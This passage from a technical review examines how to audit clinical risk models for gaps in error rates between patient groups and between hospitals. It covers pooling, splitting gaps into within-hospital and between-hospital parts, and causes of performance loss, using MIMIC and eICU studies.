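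The study also shows why a team should report both false positive rates and sensitivity. One method for making the model fairer gave more weight to some patients during training. The resulting model flagged so few patients that every group had a similar false positive rate, close to zero. But median sensitivity across ethnic groups fell from at least 70% to between 15% and 45%.

Even the same threshold can correspond to different true risks in different models. Al Noman and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, as Röösli and colleagues had. The Al Noman model flagged about 26% of White patients at that threshold, although only 10% died, so its scores were far higher than the true risks. Readers can compare false negative rates from two studies only if both report the share of patients flagged.

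Lett and colleagues had many more events, with 47,283 admissions among 160,016 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV. They trained models to reduce the false negative rate in whichever group had the highest rate. When they defined the groups by race and gender separately, the average false negative rate across the intersecting groups fell from 14.2% to 13.2%. Defining them by race and gender together lowered it to 12.5%, and AUROC barely changed. At Boston Children's Hospital, the improvement was smaller, from 10.8% to 10.2%. These gains are modest, and they are for predicting admission, which is far more common than death.

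### Broad and detailed race categories

Broad race categories can also hide gaps. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used about 418,000 visits in MIMIC-IV-ED to compare four broad groups with the 26 detailed groups inside them. Patients could report a detailed category such as "Asian – Chinese" or only a broad one. The models predicted admission, a critical outcome (death or a move to intensive care within 12 hours) and a return visit within three days.

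For each outcome, Movva and colleagues measured how much AUROC, AUPRC, false positive rates and false negative rates varied between groups. In nine of the 12 combinations of outcome and metric, performance varied more between detailed groups within a broad category than between the broad categories. Smaller groups give noisier results, which could have produced this pattern on its own, so they repeated the comparison with the broad groups shrunk to the size of the detailed ones. Performance still varied less between the broad groups.

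Much of the variation in error rates reflects how often each group had the outcome. Brazilian patients, for example, were admitted less often than White patients as a whole. The model predicted lower risks for them, so it missed more of their admissions and raised fewer false alarms. As with age groups and sepsis, even a perfect model would show some of this gap. AUROC also varied between detailed groups, though less consistently, and was not correlated with how often each group had the outcome.

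The same racial label can cover different people at different hospitals. About a fifth of the Black patients in the Boston data reported a more specific group, such as Cape Verdean, African or Caribbean, and they had fewer chronic conditions than the other Black patients. A hospital in another city will have a different mix, so its measured gap between Black and White patients could differ from Boston's even if the model performed identically for each detailed group at both hospitals. Movva and colleagues could not test this because they had data from only one emergency department.

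Teams also build the broad categories differently. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* describes sorting the 33 race entries in MIMIC-IV by their first word. This puts "Portuguese" and "South American" under "other", while Movva and colleagues counted these patients as White and Hispanic, respectively. A multi-hospital team should keep the detailed labels so it can regroup them later.

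### Dealing with small groups

The table shows the approximate margin of error for a false negative rate when the true rate is 30%, and the number of patients a group would need at a death rate of 6%.

| Deaths in the group | 95% margin of error | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±28 points | 170 |
| 20 | ±20 points | 330 |
| 50 | ±13 points | 830 |
| 100 | ±9 points | 1,700 |
| 300 | ±5 points | 5,000 |

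The study by Al Noman and colleagues used a minimum of five deaths, which is too low for judging a single hospital because one death changes the rate by 20 percentage points. A reasonable rule would be to report only raw counts for groups with fewer than ten deaths, and to draw no conclusion about one hospital's gap until both groups have at least 50 deaths. These cut-offs are conventions, and the team should set them before seeing the results.

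Large samples can make a single-hospital audit useful. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports an audit of 62,285 MIMIC-IV cases in which the model missed 38.6% of readmissions among White patients and 38.7% among Black patients. The audit's headline race gap of 3.4 points is the difference between the highest and lowest of five groups, which tends to grow with the number of groups even when they differ only by chance. If about a fifth of patients were readmitted, the 3.4-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±6 points.

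Dropping every small group would leave out the patients whom audits most often neglect, as Lum and colleagues point out. Partial pooling keeps them in. It combines each hospital's own gap with the average across hospitals:

pooled gap = w × hospital's own gap + (1 − w) × average gap

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between hospitals, and s is the standard error of the hospital's own gap. A hospital with few deaths has a large s, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average.

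Suppose the average gap is +3 points, τ is 5 points, and two hospitals each measure a gap of +20 points. The first has 20 deaths in the minority group and 80 in the majority group, so s is 11.5 points, w is 0.16 and the pooled gap is about +6 points. The second has eight times as many deaths in each group, so s is 4 points, w is 0.60 and the pooled gap is about +13 points.

The same model gives the probability that a gap exceeds a limit that matters to the hospital. If the limit is 5 points, the probability is about 56% at the first hospital and over 99% at the second. For an audit, this probability is more useful than testing each gap for statistical significance, because a small hospital could have a serious gap that isn't statistically significant. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) uses a similar rule to select patient groups for an intervention,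 including a group only when the estimated benefit is probably above a set level.

*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that pooling helps most when a hospital's own estimate is noisy and its true value is close to the average, but does harm when the true value is far from the average. In the example, replacing the first hospital's estimate entirely with the average would reduce the expected squared error only if the hospital's true gap were within 11.5 points of the average. If the true gap were 20 points, pooling would hide it. Reports should therefore show each hospital's raw gap and number of events beside the pooled estimate.

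Other methods borrow information between groups as well as between hospitals. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes fitting one regression to the performance of all the groups. An estimate for Black women on Medicare can then draw on results for other Black patients, other women and other people on Medicare. *SureMap* (2024) also combines results from several organisations that use the same model, and reports that adding even one organisation improved the estimates. Its tests used speech recognition and tabular data, so the method still needs testing on hospital records.

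With only four health systems, a team would do better to report each system's signed gap and try several plausible values of τ. A small hospital with a large but uncertain raw gap can also add data from its own patients in earlier years, provided the model, the outcome definition and the way staff record race have stayed the same.

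## Separating gaps within hospitals from gaps between them

A model can also fail a group if patients in that group more often go to hospitals where the model misses more cases in everyone. Gaps measured within each hospital do not include this effect, and an audit of a single hospital cannot detect it.

The gap measured at one hospital can also differ from the gap at others because the patients who reach a given kind of hospital vary from city to city. Boston University School of Public Health's *Black and Poor New Yorkers Largely Shut Out of Major Academic Hospitals* (2017) reports that few Black New Yorkers get care at the city's elite private academic hospitals, in contrast to Boston. A subgroup gap in MIMIC's Boston data may therefore be a poor estimate of the gap even at a similar hospital in New York.

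Referrals can distort the comparison further. Suppose most of a teaching hospital's Black patients live nearby and arrive with ordinary emergencies, while many of its White patients are transfers with rare or advanced disease. A gap between the two groups would then partly reflect the difference between local and transferred patients. This is hard to correct. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model can be optimal for each group in the data and still be unequally calibrated across groups in the wider population if the chance of entering the data depends on the outcome and also on group membership or the predictors.

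### Splitting the gap in false negative rates

With data from several hospitals, a team can divide the overall gap into a within-hospital part and a between-hospital part. The calculation uses two quantities for each group at each hospital:

- F₁ₕ is the share of group 1's outcome cases that the model misses at hospital h, and F₀ₕ is the same share for group 0.
- w₁ₕ is the share of all group 1's outcome cases that hospital h treats, and w₀ₕ is the same share for group 0.

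Group 1's false negative rate across all hospitals is Σ w₁ₕF₁ₕ, and group 0's is Σ w₀ₕF₀ₕ. The pooled gap is the difference between them. Adding and subtracting Σ w₁ₕF₀ₕ, the rate group 1 would have if every hospital missed its cases only as often as group 0's, gives

pooled gap = Σ w₁ₕ(F₁ₕ − F₀ₕ) + Σ (w₁ₕ − w₀ₕ)F₀ₕ

The first sum is the within-hospital gap and the second is the between-hospital gap. The weights depend only on patients who had the outcome, so a hospital with many Black patients but few deaths among them has little influence on the result.

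The table gives two examples, each with 1,000 deaths among Black patients (group 1) and 1,000 among White patients (group 0).

| Deaths the model missed | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, Black patients | 40 of 200 (20%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |
| Example 1, White patients | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Example 2, Black patients | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
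| Example 2, White patients | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

In the first example, the model misses the same share of deaths in both groups at each hospital, so the within-hospital gap is zero. But 80% of the deaths among Black patients occur at the hospital where the model performs worse, compared with 20% of those among White patients. The between-hospital gap is therefore (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Auditors at either hospital would find no gap between the groups, even though the model missed 120 more deaths among Black patients than among White patients across the two hospitals.

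In the second example, the gap is −20 points at Hospital A and +20 points at Hospital B. Each hospital treats half of each group's cases, so the two gaps cancel and the pooled gap is zero. The within-hospital sum is zero as well, even though the model treats the groups very differently at both hospitals. A team therefore needs to report the individual gaps, or an estimate of how much the true gaps vary, beside the sum. (Singh and colleagues saw gaps change sign between eICU hospitals, though chance could explain much of that.)

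The size of each part can depend on which group serves as the reference. If Hospital B in the first example had missed 60% of deaths among its Black patients instead of 40%, the pooled gap would be 28 points, which the formula divides into 16 within hospitals and 12 between them. Using White patients' weights for the first sum and Black patients' error rates for the second also gives 28 points, but divides them into 4 within hospitals and 24 between them.

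Both versions are correct, and they describe different remedies. If Hospital B lowered its miss rate for Black patients to its rate for White patients, a 12-point gap would remain. If Black patients instead went to the two hospitals in the same proportions as White patients, a 4-point gap would remain. Both versions are worth reporting when they differ this much.

Each hospital has to supply only four counts, the number of outcome cases and the number of missed cases in each group. A network such as CLIF could calculate the split from these counts without moving patient records. Resampling whole hospitals gives an interval for each part. F₀ₕ cannot be calculated for hospitals that have cases in group 1 but none in group 0. Dropping these hospitals removes the most segregated ones, where the between-hospital gap may be largest.

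With many small hospitals, a regression is more stable. Lloren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring hospital‐specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities*, developed one for readmission rates that also suits missed cases. A team would fit it only to patients who had the outcome:

log-odds of a miss = a + b(x − x̄ₕ) + c(x̄ₕ − x̄) + uₕ + vₕ(x − x̄ₕ)

Here x is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0, x̄ₕ is group 1's share of the cases at hospital h, and x̄ is the average of those shares. The average within-hospital gap is b. A positive c means the model misses more cases at hospitals where group 1 has a larger share. The random effects uₕ and vₕ let the overall miss rate and the gap vary by hospital. A simpler model with only x and a random hospital effect would combine b and c into one number.

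Changing the alert threshold can also remove the between-hospital gap in false negative rates without changing the model. If every hospital sets its threshold to catch 60% of cases, as Wong and colleagues did for the Epic Sepsis Model, each hospital misses 40% overall, and differences in where groups are treated no longer add to the gap. The hospitals then differ in their false alarms instead, so a team that sets local thresholds should also separate the within-hospital and between-hospital gaps in positive predictive value.

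### Why AUROC does not split this way

The same algebra works for any measure that is an average over individual patients, as long as the weights match the measure's denominator. For false positive rates, the weights are shares of the patients without the outcome, and for positive predictive value they are shares of the flagged patients. AUROC, however, is an average over pairs of patients, and pooling adds pairs of patients from different hospitals, which no single hospital's AUROC includes.

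These extra pairs can create a subgroup gap even when there is none within any hospital. In the earlier example, a model gives every patient their hospital's death rate, 5% at one hospital and 15% at the other. If half of the Black patients go to each hospital, their pooled AUROC is 0.64. If all the White patients go to one hospital, their AUROC is 0.5. The model ranks patients equally badly at both hospitals, so the gap of 0.14 doesn't come from a gap within either hospital or from one group going where the model ranks patients better.

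Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, recommend the centre-adjusted AUROC for studies like theirs, which followed 1,219 heart surgery patients at six centres for acute kidney injury. This measure is a weighted average of the hospitals' own AUROCs, Σ wₕ × AUROCₕ, where wₕ is hospital h's share of the outcome cases. Because it compares only patients at the same hospital, a team can calculate it for each group and then split the gap between groups exactly as for false negative rates.

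The adjusted AUROC is an average across hospitals, and Meisner and colleagues argue that the spread between hospitals matters too. They would consider giving up a little overall performance for more consistency between hospitals, such as choosing a score with an average of 0.68 and a range of 0.64 to 0.72 over one with an average of 0.70 and a range of 0.55 to 0.85. The same reasoning applies to patient groups, since the score with the higher average is the worse choice for a group whose cases are mostly at the hospital with an AUROC of 0.55.

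### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

In *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Hamman and Dutta (2023) formally describe how fairness within sites can differ from fairness overall. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing their records. Hamman and Dutta measure disparity by mutual information, which is how much a model's prediction reveals about a person's group. It is 0 bits if the prediction reveals nothing and 1 bit if it fully identifies which of two equally common groups the person is in.

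They define global disparity across all the sites and local disparity within them, and split each into two parts:

global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

Unique disparity appears both overall and within sites. Redundant disparity appears only overall, because the prediction and the site carry the same information about the group. Masked disparity appears only when someone looks at the prediction and the site together. Hamman and Dutta illustrate each type with a model that approves loans for men and women at two banks.

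| Type | Who uses each bank | Who gets a loan | Global disparity | Local disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Men and women equally at both | All men and no women | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant | 90% women at one, 90% men at the other | Everyone at the mostly male bank, nobody at the other | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Masked | Men and women equally at both | Only men at one bank, only women at the other | 0 | 1 bit |

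Among patients who died, the first worked example above has purely redundant disparity and the second has purely masked disparity.

The paper's theorems follow from these equations. If any redundant disparity remains, removing all local disparity can't bring global disparity to zero, so a model could pass an audit at every hospital and still serve two groups unequally across a country. Hamman and Dutta give the example of one hospital with mostly White patients and another with mostly Black patients. If any masked disparity remains, a model that is fair overall is unfair at some sites, so a company's pooled audit can't replace a check at the hospital that plans to use the model.

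Two further theorems give the conditions under which one kind of fairness guarantees the other. Local fairness leads to global fairness only if redundant disparity is zero, as it always is when every site has the same mix of groups. If masked disparity is zero, local disparity can't exceed global disparity, so a model that is fair overall is also fair at each site. Hamman and Dutta point to counterexamples in which a model flags the same share of people at every site but redundant disparity remains.

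These definitions need some adaptation for clinical models because they compare who gets flagged rather than who gets missed. A mortality model should flag more patients at a hospital with sicker patients. If that hospital's patients are mostly from one group, the difference counts as redundant disparity even when every prediction is correct. Restricting the calculation to patients who had the outcome solves this, and Hamman and Dutta describe that extension. Their experiments used simulated data and the standard Adult dataset, divided artificially between clients, so they don't show how large each part of the disparity is in hospitals.

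Bits are also hard to interpret. In the first worked example, the 12-point gap in missed deaths is only about 0.012 bits. An audit report is clearer if it gives the split in percentage points, along with the spread of the hospitals' gaps to reveal any masked disparity.

### What studies of patient outcomes have found

The best evidence on how much of a racial gap lies between hospitals comes from research on deaths and readmissions. This research covers patients' care and outcomes, not the accuracy of any algorithm. It is still relevant because a between-hospital gap in a model's errors can arise only if different groups go to different hospitals.

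In *Patient and Hospital Factors Associated With Differences in Mortality Rates*, Asch, Islam and colleagues (2021) studied 44,217 Medicare patients with COVID-19 at 1,188 US hospitals between January and September 2020. Within 30 days, 13.48% of Black patients and 12.86% of White patients died in hospital or left for a hospice. The table shows how the odds ratio for Black compared with White patients changed as the researchers adjusted for more factors.

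| Adjusted for | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.12) |
| Age and sex | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.32) |
| Age, sex, local income, other illnesses, nursing home residence and admission date | 1.11 (1.03 to 1.19) |
| All of these and region | 1.10 (1.02 to 1.18) |
| All of these and state, instead of region | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.14) |
| All of these and hospital, instead of region or state | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

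The raw rates were similar partly because the Black patients were almost four years younger on average. After adjustment for patient characteristics and admission date, the rates were 12.32% and 11.27%, a gap of 1.05 percentage points. Adjusting for hospital as well reduced the gap to 0.17 points, so about five-sixths of the adjusted gap was between hospitals.

Asch and colleagues also simulated sending the Black patients to the same hospitals as the White patients, in the same proportions. In the simulation, the Black patients' rate of death or hospice discharge fell from 13.48% to 12.23%. The published interval for this reduction, 1.20 to 1.30 percentage points, looks too narrow because it comes from repeating the random reassignment 1,000 times, which doesn't capture the uncertainty about how good each hospital was.

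The results don't rule out a within-hospital gap either, since the interval after adjusting for hospital extends to 1.10. They also don't show whether hospitals or states matter more. Adjusting for state alone removed nearly half of the effect, while adjusting for the four broad regions barely changed it. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may have arisen at state level. The eICU database identifies regions but not states, so a team using it could compare hospitals within a region but couldn't separate hospital effects from state effects.

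Earlier studies had mostly found no racial difference in COVID-19 deaths after adjusting for patient characteristics. Asch and colleagues suggest that many were too small and took place in single health systems, where both patients and hospitals are more alike.

Downing, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities With Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized*, reached a different conclusion for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. They compared Black and White patients at the same hospitals, using Medicare records from 2009 to 2011.

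| Within-hospital difference, Black minus White | Death within 30 days | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −0.57 points (not significant) | +4.3 points |
| Heart failure | −4.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Pneumonia | −1.0 points (borderline) | +3.7 points |

Hospitals with a larger share of Black patients did not have higher death rates, and their readmission rates were at most slightly higher. Hospitals that did well for White patients generally did well for Black patients too. Downing and colleagues conclude that the causes affect the whole health system and are not concentrated in particular hospitals.

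They have stronger evidence against a gap between hospitals than for a gap within them. They calculated each group's rate at a hospital by multiplying a standardised ratio by the group's overall observed rate. The ratios were nearly the same for both groups, so the differences in the table may mostly reflect the groups' overall rates, which include any effect of going to different hospitals.

The study also left out 74% to 91% of hospitals, depending on the analysis, because they had fewer than 25 patients in one of the groups. The remaining hospitals were larger and more often teaching hospitals. When Downing and colleagues lowered the minimum to ten patients, up to 40% of hospitals qualified and the results were similar. Asch and colleagues required only one Black and one White patient, so they kept many more of the segregated hospitals. The two studies also covered different diseases and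 periods, and a new disease that overwhelmed some hospitals may have produced unusually large differences between hospitals.

Lloren and colleagues give better evidence of within-hospital differences because their regression separates them from differences between hospitals. In Medicare data from 2012 to 2015, among patients treated at the same hospital, Black patients had higher odds of readmission than White patients, by 8% after a heart attack, 4% after heart failure and 15% after pneumonia. The gap varied significantly between hospitals for heart attack and pneumonia, with estimates for pneumonia ranging from about 1 to 4 percentage points.

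They also found that hospitals with high overall readmission rates tended to have larger racial gaps, with a correlation of 0.87 for heart failure. Much of this correlation may be due to measuring the gaps in percentage points. For heart failure, the odds ratio barely varied between hospitals, but the same odds ratio produces a larger percentage-point gap where readmission is more common. Likewise, for false negative rates, the same odds ratio produces a larger percentage-point gap at a hospital where the model misses 40% of cases than at one where it misses 10%.

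A gap can also persist while care improves at every kind of hospital. Lam, Raphael and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Racial Disparities in Mortality After Cancer Surgery in the US*, analysed 870,929 operations at 2,761 hospitals. Between 2007–2008 and 2015–2016, deaths within 30 days fell from 4.84% to 3.81% for Black patients and from 4.29% to 3.09% for White patients, so the gap did not narrow. They fitted the trend with and without adjustment for hospital, and attributed nearly all of the improvement to changes within hospitals. This analysis separates changes over time within hospitals from those between them, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.73-point gap lies between hospitals.

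Together these studies suggest that the balance between within-hospital and between-hospital gaps depends on the disease and the outcome. They can't show how a model's errors divide within and between hospitals, because that also depends on whether the model does worse at the hospitals that one group uses more. A multi-hospital evaluation needs to test this. Model performance varies between hospitals, and groups clearly do go to different ones. In the data from Asch and colleagues, 12% of patients were at hospitals where more than half of the sample was Black, and 30% were at hospitals where less than a tenth was Black.

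### Whether to adjust for hospital

The unadjusted gap shows whether a model misses cases more often in one group across all the hospitals that use it. A regulator, a health ministry or a company with hundreds of client hospitals needs this figure. A patient whose case is missed is no better off if the model misses cases just as often in everyone else at the same hospital.

The gap adjusted for hospital shows whether the model performs differently for different patient groups at the same hospital. A hospital's safety committee needs this figure because staff can act on it. A within-hospital gap is a reason to examine how the model and the hospital's data work for the affected group. A between-hospital gap calls for improving performance at the hospitals where the model does badly, perhaps through a new threshold, faster blood tests or retraining.

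Reporting only the gap adjusted for hospital can hide a serious problem. Asch and colleagues point out that residential segregation and referral patterns help determine which hospital a Black patient goes to. Adjusting for hospital sets these factors aside, although they may be part of what causes the harm. A model could miss 40% of sepsis cases at a hospital whose patients are nearly all Black and still pass an internal fairness audit, because the hospital has too few other patients for a comparison.

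The US Medicare agency uses two comparisons that avoid this. According to the Quality Reporting Center (2024), its within-facility method compares patients with and without a social risk factor, such as eligibility for both Medicare and Medicaid, at the same facility. Its across-facility method compares a facility's results for patients with that risk factor to the national average. For a prediction model, the across-facility method would compare one hospital's false negative rate for Black patients with the rate for Black patients at all participating hospitals. Lloren and colleagues also recommend publishing within-hospital gaps alongside between-hospital gaps and overall quality, since a hospital that serves everyone badly may have no within-hospital gap.

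Adjusting for case mix is a separate decision. Within a hospital, a team could weight the White patients so that their ages and test results resemble those of the Black patients, then compare false negative rates again. If the gap disappears, that doesn't show that the model works properly for both groups. Pfohl and colleagues show theoretically that when the predictors relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups, weighting on all of them equalises the performance of any model that doesn't use group membership, however inaccurate it is. Comparing calibration between groups is more informative, because the best possible model passes that test under the same assumption and a poor one generally doesn't.

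### A model that passed in all 16 groups

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, the MIMIC-IV study cited earlier for its racial gaps, reports that its model met its fairness limits in all 16 demographic groups, defined by race or ethnicity, age, gender and insurance. The largest difference in AUROC was 0.030, against a limit of 0.05, and the largest difference in false negative rate was 3.4 percentage points, against a limit of 10.

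This is useful evidence about one model at Beth Israel Deaconess. If about 18% of each group returned within 30 days, the near-zero difference in false negative rates between Black and White patients has a 95% margin of error of around ±2.4 percentage points, or slightly more because some patients had several admissions. This makes a five-point gap between these groups unlikely at that hospital and threshold, and few single-site audits can exclude a gap that small.

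Passing means little because the limits were generous. The test set included roughly 2,000 readmissions among Black patients, so the model could have missed about 200 more of them than it would have at the White patients' miss rate and still met the 10-point limit. *KAISEN* warns that a clean audit can mean that the model has no disparity, that the auditors looked at the wrong features, or that the smallest group was too small to reveal one. The study also defined each group by a single characteristic, so it didn't check intersecting groups like those that Al Noman and colleagues examined.

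The study also goes beyond its evidence when it attributes its largest AUROC gap, a difference of 0.030 between insurance groups, to the complexity of patients with different insurers "rather than algorithmic bias". It reports no analysis that separates these two explanations, such as a comparison of patients with similar illnesses under different insurance.

The result can't support any conclusion about a between-hospital gap, because with one hospital w₁ₕ and w₀ₕ both equal 1 and the second sum in the formula is zero whatever the model does. The result also doesn't establish that the within-hospital gap would be small elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that using a single academic centre limits how far its findings apply to community and rural hospitals.

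Readmission is also harder to measure than death in hospital, because MIMIC-IV records only returns to the same hospital. A patient who goes to another one counts as not readmitted. *Racial Disparities in 7-Day Readmissions from an Adult Hospital Medicine Service*, a study from San Francisco, lists this among its limitations and notes that it is common in areas with several hospitals close together. MIMIC-IV's hospital is in Boston, which is such an area.

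The missing readmissions could hide a gap. Suppose 100 patients in each group are readmitted. Among Black patients, 70 return to the original hospital and the model misses 27 of them, while 30 go elsewhere and it misses 18. Among White patients, 90 return to the original hospital and the model misses 35, while 10 go elsewhere and it misses 6. The audit's false negative rate would be 39% in both groups, but the true rates would be 45% for Black patients and 41% for White patients.

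This model could plausibly have a higher miss rate for patients who go to other hospitals. Its strongest predictor by far was the number of admissions in the previous 12 months, and MIMIC-IV counts only admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients who divide their care between hospitals would therefore appear to have had fewer admissions than they did, and would get lower scores. Outside researchers can't check this because the data are de-identified. The hospital could check it for its older patients by linking its records to Medicare claims, which also show readmissions to other hospitals.

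## Finding out why hospitals differ

Dividing a gap into within-hospital and between-hospital parts shows where a model makes its errors, but not why it makes more of them at one hospital than at another. The remedy depends on the reason. If a hospital's death rate is higher than the model predicts, the hospital can shift the predicted risks upwards, but that won't help if the model relies on tests the hospital seldom orders.

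### Six possible causes

| Cause | What is different at the new hospital | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | More patients of a kind whose outcomes are hard to predict | Reweighting the original hospital's patients to match reproduces most of the loss |
| Outcome frequency | The outcome is more or less common than the model expects | Predicted risks are too low or too high for nearly everyone, but AUROC holds up |
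| Treatment policy | Doctors treat similar patients differently | Patients with the same measurements have different outcomes, and models that use treatments as inputs lose the most |
| Measurement habits | Staff take measurements more or less often, or at other times | Average values match, but the number and timing of measurements don't |
| Equipment | A device or laboratory method gives different readings | One variable is higher or lower in otherwise similar patients, often from a particular date |
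| Errors that differ by group | A measurement is less accurate in some patients | Only comparison with a more accurate method reveals it |

Case mix can have a large effect on a model's performance even when the hospital and the definition of sepsis stay the same. Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) tested one model throughout a hospital in Palma de Mallorca, where a single expert team had confirmed the sepsis cases (*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*). The model's AUROC was 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on other medical wards and 0.857 in critical care. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern with the Epic Sepsis Model.

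Borges-Sa and colleagues also compared 61 clinical variables in patients with and without sepsis. In the emergency department, 58 differed significantly, but only 23 did in intensive care. Some of that drop is probably because intensive care had fewer cases, which makes differences harder to detect. Pooling patients from different services can also hide differences. Glasgow Coma Scale scores differed significantly in eight of the nine services studied, but not in the hospital as a whole.

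Hospitals can differ in how often they measure a variable even when its average values are similar. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) compares MIMIC-III, which comes from Boston, with the US regions in eICU and finds nearly identical averages for most variables. But FiO2, the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, was recorded between two and four times as often in MIMIC-III as in the eICU regions. Measurement frequency can also change within one hospital. In MIMIC-IV, the median number of measurements of a laboratory test per intensive-care stay rose from three before COVID-19 to four during it, according to *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*.

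### Comparing and reweighting the patients

A team should first rule out harmonisation errors, such as a wrong unit, because they can look like any of the six causes. It can then work through four steps:

1. Compare the two hospitals' patients on each variable, including how often staff measured it.
2. Train a classifier to guess which hospital each patient came from. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the records are alike, while one near 1 means that the hospitals have hardly any similar patients. Training the classifier once on patient traits and once on measurement counts shows which of them differs more.
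3. Use the classifier to reweight the original hospital's patients so that, as a group, they resemble those at the new hospital.
4. Recalculate the model's performance on the reweighted patients and see how much of the loss remains unexplained.

The comparison in step 1 is not enough, because almost any two hospitals differ in some way and many differences don't affect a given model.

Suppose a model gives every low-severity patient a 5% risk of dying and every high-severity patient a 30% risk. Both risks match the death rates at the original hospital. At the new hospital, 5% of low-severity patients still die, but 50% of high-severity patients die. The table uses the Brier score, for which lower is better.

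| | Low-severity patients | High-severity patients | Error, low severity | Error, high severity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 80% | 20% | 0.0475 | 0.21 | 0.080 |
| Original hospital, reweighted | 40% | 60% | 0.0475 | 0.21 | 0.145 |
| New hospital | 40% | 60% | 0.0475 | 0.29 | 0.193 |

Each patient's weight is the share of patients with the same severity at the new hospital divided by their share at the original one. The weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for low severity and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for high severity. With many variables, nobody can calculate these shares directly, but the classifier provides the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of patients from each hospital, a patient's weight is the classifier's odds that the patient came from the new hospital.

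The Brier score is worse by 0.113 at the new hospital, and reweighting reproduces 0.065 of that. This part is due to case mix, since deaths among high-severity patients are harder to predict even when the predicted risk is correct. The other 0.048 arises because high-severity patients die more often at the new hospital than the model predicts. The reason could be treatment policy or something the severity measure misses, such as patients arriving later in their illness.

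Reweighting also makes the results less precise. In the example, 1,000 reweighted patients give about as much information as 500 unweighted ones. If the original hospital had no high-severity patients at all, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides the loss more finely, into parts due to differences in baseline traits such as age, in other variables among patients with the same baseline traits, and in outcomes among patients who match on everything recorded. It then estimates how much each variable contributes to each part.

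### Pike's test of trends and measurement patterns

In October 2026, Pike reported a study of whether measurement habits stop a mortality model from transferring. Pike compared models with progressively more inputs, all predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care:

- The snapshot model used mainly the latest value of each measurement.
- The trend model added summaries of how the values had changed, how abnormal they had been and how much they had varied.
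- The timing model added how often staff had taken each measurement, and when.

Pike trained the models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients from the years after the Boston hospital adopted MetaVision, and tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital and 43,878 patients from 204 eICU hospitals. The main measure was log loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the outcome that occurred). Lower values are better, and confident wrong predictions raise it sharply.

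| Change in log loss (95% interval) | Later Boston patients | eICU, weighted by patient | eICU, hospitals weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding trends | −0.0136 (−0.0155 to −0.0115) | −0.0145 (−0.0170 to −0.0120) | −0.0139 (−0.0178 to −0.0100) |
| Adding timing | −0.0056 (−0.0071 to −0.0042) | +0.0011 (−0.0009 to +0.0036) | +0.0034 (+0.0004 to +0.0064) |

Trends improved predictions in Boston and elsewhere, raising the AUROC in eICU from 0.790 to 0.819. Timing helped in Boston but gave no clear benefit in eICU, and it made predictions worse when each hospital was given equal weight.

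Timing improved predictions at 57% of the 79 larger hospitals (those with at least 100 patients, 20 deaths and 20 survivors) but at 48% of all 204 hospitals. On average, a small hospital would have done better with the trend model.

These results could mean that timing does little to predict a patient's risk outside Boston, or that it can help but the model had learned patterns specific to Boston. Pike's other tests support the second explanation. When Pike trained the models on eICU, timing improved predictions both in Boston and at eICU hospitals held out of training. It still helped in Boston when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the Boston set. Adding MIMIC-IV to the Boston training data, which brought more patients but no new hospitals, produced no clear benefit in eICU.

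This is some of the best evidence that training on data from many hospitals helps for reasons beyond having more patients. However, Pike points out that MIMIC and eICU also differ in their patients, clinical practice and variable definitions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having more hospitals.

Pike also deleted about three-quarters of the measurements from the eICU test records, keeping the same number for each patient. Keeping measurements spread across the 48 hours, rather than a random selection, lowered log loss by 0.043 for the timing model and 0.007 for the trend model. In a separate test, deleting the last 12 hours of measurements raised log loss more than deleting the same number at random, by 0.032 for the timing model and 0.007 for the trend model. A change in a hospital's blood-test schedule could therefore harm the timing model much more than the trend model,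 even if the number of tests stayed the same. These changes were simulated, though, and staff decide when to measure partly by how ill the patient is.

The finding about trends is more secure than the one about timing. When Pike refitted the models on 30 resampled versions of the Boston training data, adding trends improved the eICU predictions all 30 times, while adding timing improved them 11 times. Trends also improved the eICU predictions of three other types of model, but a penalised logistic regression got worse as Pike added inputs.

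### Dividing a loss among several causes

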